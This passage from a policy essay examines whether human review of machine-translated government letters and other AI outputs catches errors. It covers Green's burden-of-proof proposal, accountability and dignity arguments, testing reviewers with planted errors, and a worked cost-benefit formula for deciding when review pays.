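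In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges' discretion, but it had no data on how well judges could recognise a wrong score.

The translation evidence supports part of Green's argument. Professionals missed many planted errors, and readers of a reviewed text can't know this. But the claim that people can't do the job is too strong for post-editing, since unaided translators in the experiment by Sarti's team still cut major errors by about half. Green was writing mainly about predictions and official decisions, where his argument is more convincing because the reviewer has no source text to check against.

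His concern about legitimacy also applies to Article 50(4) and AB 3030, which exempt organisations from a disclosure requirement when a person reviews the output. It applies less to the high-risk rules and M-25-21, since adding a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a system from either.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could proceed. M-25-21 covers part of the first step, because agencies must test the AI and assess its effects, but they don't have to show that their reviewers catch its errors. It doesn't require democratic review and approval.

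The proposal could also keep useful software out of offices whose current methods are worse. Agencies don't have to prove that human caseworkers make few mistakes before hiring them. Parents in Orange County's courts would have waited for their translated reports while officials gathered evidence. A fairer test would compare the software and its reviewer with the agency's current method.

### Accountability and dignity

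Some people defend human review on grounds other than how many errors it catches. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes several jobs a person can do in an automated system besides correcting it, such as taking responsibility, justifying a decision, slowing the process down or protecting the dignity of the people affected. A reviewer who misses half the errors might still do some of these jobs well. The three law professors think lawmakers should decide which job they want done and design the rule for it. Few of the laws above do this.

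Accountability is a good reason to require a named reviewer, but only if that person has enough time and authority to change the result. Madeleine Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often take the blame for failures in automated systems they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. A post-editor who gets two minutes for a four-hundred-word letter is in that position, and signing it makes them easier to blame without making the letter more accurate.

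In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue from dignity that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. On this view, someone who loses their benefits has a reason to want a human decision-maker even if software would be more accurate.

This is a serious argument for having a person decide a claim, but it gives less support to having one hurriedly check a draft, because the claimant never meets the reviewer and can't explain anything to them. A right to put the case to a person afterward, as in M-25-21's provision on appeals, respects the claimant more. That right helps only if the claimant can understand the letter and knows the deadline, so the accuracy of the translation still matters.

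### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency could gather the evidence Green wants by planting errors in its reviewers' ordinary work. Airport security software already does something similar. It inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

For translation, an agency could insert critical errors that its software has made in the past into new drafts. The reviewers would know that tests happen but not where. After each review, the system would restore the correct text wherever the reviewer had missed a planted error, before releasing the letter.

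An agency can use the same test to estimate how many real errors remain, as software engineers have done since the 1970s. Suppose it plants 100 errors in 20,000 sentences, and the reviewers correct 60 of them along with 24 critical errors that the machine made. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, those 24 are about 60% of the machine's critical errors, so it made about 40 (24 ÷ 0.6) and about 16 remain. The machine's critical error rate is then about 0.2%, and the reviewers' detection rate is 60%.

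If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the agency will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch and underestimate how many remain. Planting the software's own past mistakes should reduce this problem. Planting also makes errors more common (in this example, 0.7% of sentences instead of 0.2%), and reviewers may look harder when they find errors more often. The measured detection rate would then be too high for ordinary work, but this could also be a reason to keep testing permanently, because the tests would keep reviewers alert.

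The effort is modest for a large agency. At 40 sentences an hour, reviewing 20,000 sentences takes 500 hours, or about two and a half weeks for a team of five. A small office with one Somali reviewer would need three months for the same test, so it would have to pool its results with other offices.

A second translator would still have to check for errors the reviewers introduce. Managers should also be careful about punishing individuals for poor scores, since a frightened reviewer may change sentences that were already right.

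The method extends to some other kinds of AI output. A clinic could plant errors in the draft replies to patients that its doctors review, as Biro's team did in a simulation, provided the system stopped those drafts from reaching patients. A benefits office could insert fictional cases with known answers. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and a test like this would be a sensible way to do it.

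### When review pays

The results can feed into a decision about whether review is worth having. With the symbols from the formula for errors that reach readers, the number of critical errors that review prevents is:

N × (e × d − a)

If L is the average harm of a critical error, review pays when:

N × L × (e × d − a) > C + D

C is the cost of the review and D is the harm from the delay. The formula assumes that the errors reviewers catch are as harmful on average as the ones they miss or introduce.

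Here are two invented examples. In the first, an agency sends 1,000 machine-translated letters denying benefits, each with 20 sentences and 400 words. A critical error, such as a wrong appeal deadline, costs a family $4,000 in one case out of four, so L is $1,000. In the second, the agency posts a three-sentence notice of its office hours. If the notice is wrong, 50 people will each waste $20 on a trip to a closed office, so L is again $1,000. A reviewer corrects 800 words an hour and costs $50 an hour.

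| | 1,000 denial letters | One office-hours notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences (N) | 20,000 | 3 |
| Machine's critical error rate (e) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 50% |
| New critical errors per sentence (a) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Average harm of a critical error (L) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit of review | $40,000 | $1.50 |
| Cost of review (C) | $25,000 | $3.75 |
| Harm of delay (D) | $5,000 | $0 |

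The benefit of reviewing the letters is only slightly greater than the cost. Review would no longer be worth its cost if the machine's error rate fell below 0.4%, or if reviewers caught only 35% of the errors, which would reduce the benefit to $25,000. An agency that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch can't tell whether review is worth its cost.

The agency could save far more by changing how it reviews the letters. Suppose 16 of the 20 sentences are the same in every letter. A translator can check those once for about $20, then spend six minutes on the other four sentences in each letter, for about $5,000 across all the letters. The expected benefit is still $40,000, but the cost of review falls by about 80%. An error in the shared text would reach all 1,000 families, so it would be worth paying a second or third translator to check it.

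On these figures, the office-hours notice isn't worth reviewing, but it would be if more than 125 people were likely to make the wasted trip. A harmless-looking notice at a busy office may deserve more attention than it would get under a rule based only on document type.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares review with no review, but an agency usually has other choices. When a machine makes errors in most sections of a text, as the Seattle software did in Somali, review may pass the test easily even though translating from scratch would be better. When review fails the test, an agency might still call the person or simplify the English.

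The formula also treats all harm as interchangeable, so one family's loss of $1,000 counts the same as 50 wasted bus trips, although most people would consider the family's loss worse. Because it measures harm in money, it gives less protection to someone with a small benefit, who may depend on every dollar. It also gives no weight to accountability or dignity, so anyone who values a human decision for those reasons has to add them separately.

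Rights are the hardest of the formula's omissions to fix. If Somali translators charged twice as much as Spanish ones, the formula could justify checking the Spanish letters and not the Somali ones, unless the software's higher error rate in Somali made up the difference. But people who are about to lose their benefits need to know why and how to appeal, whatever language they speak. HHS's duty to provide meaningful access is owed to each patient individually. An agency could respect this by first deciding which information everyone must receive correctly, then using the formula only to choose the cheapest way to provide it.
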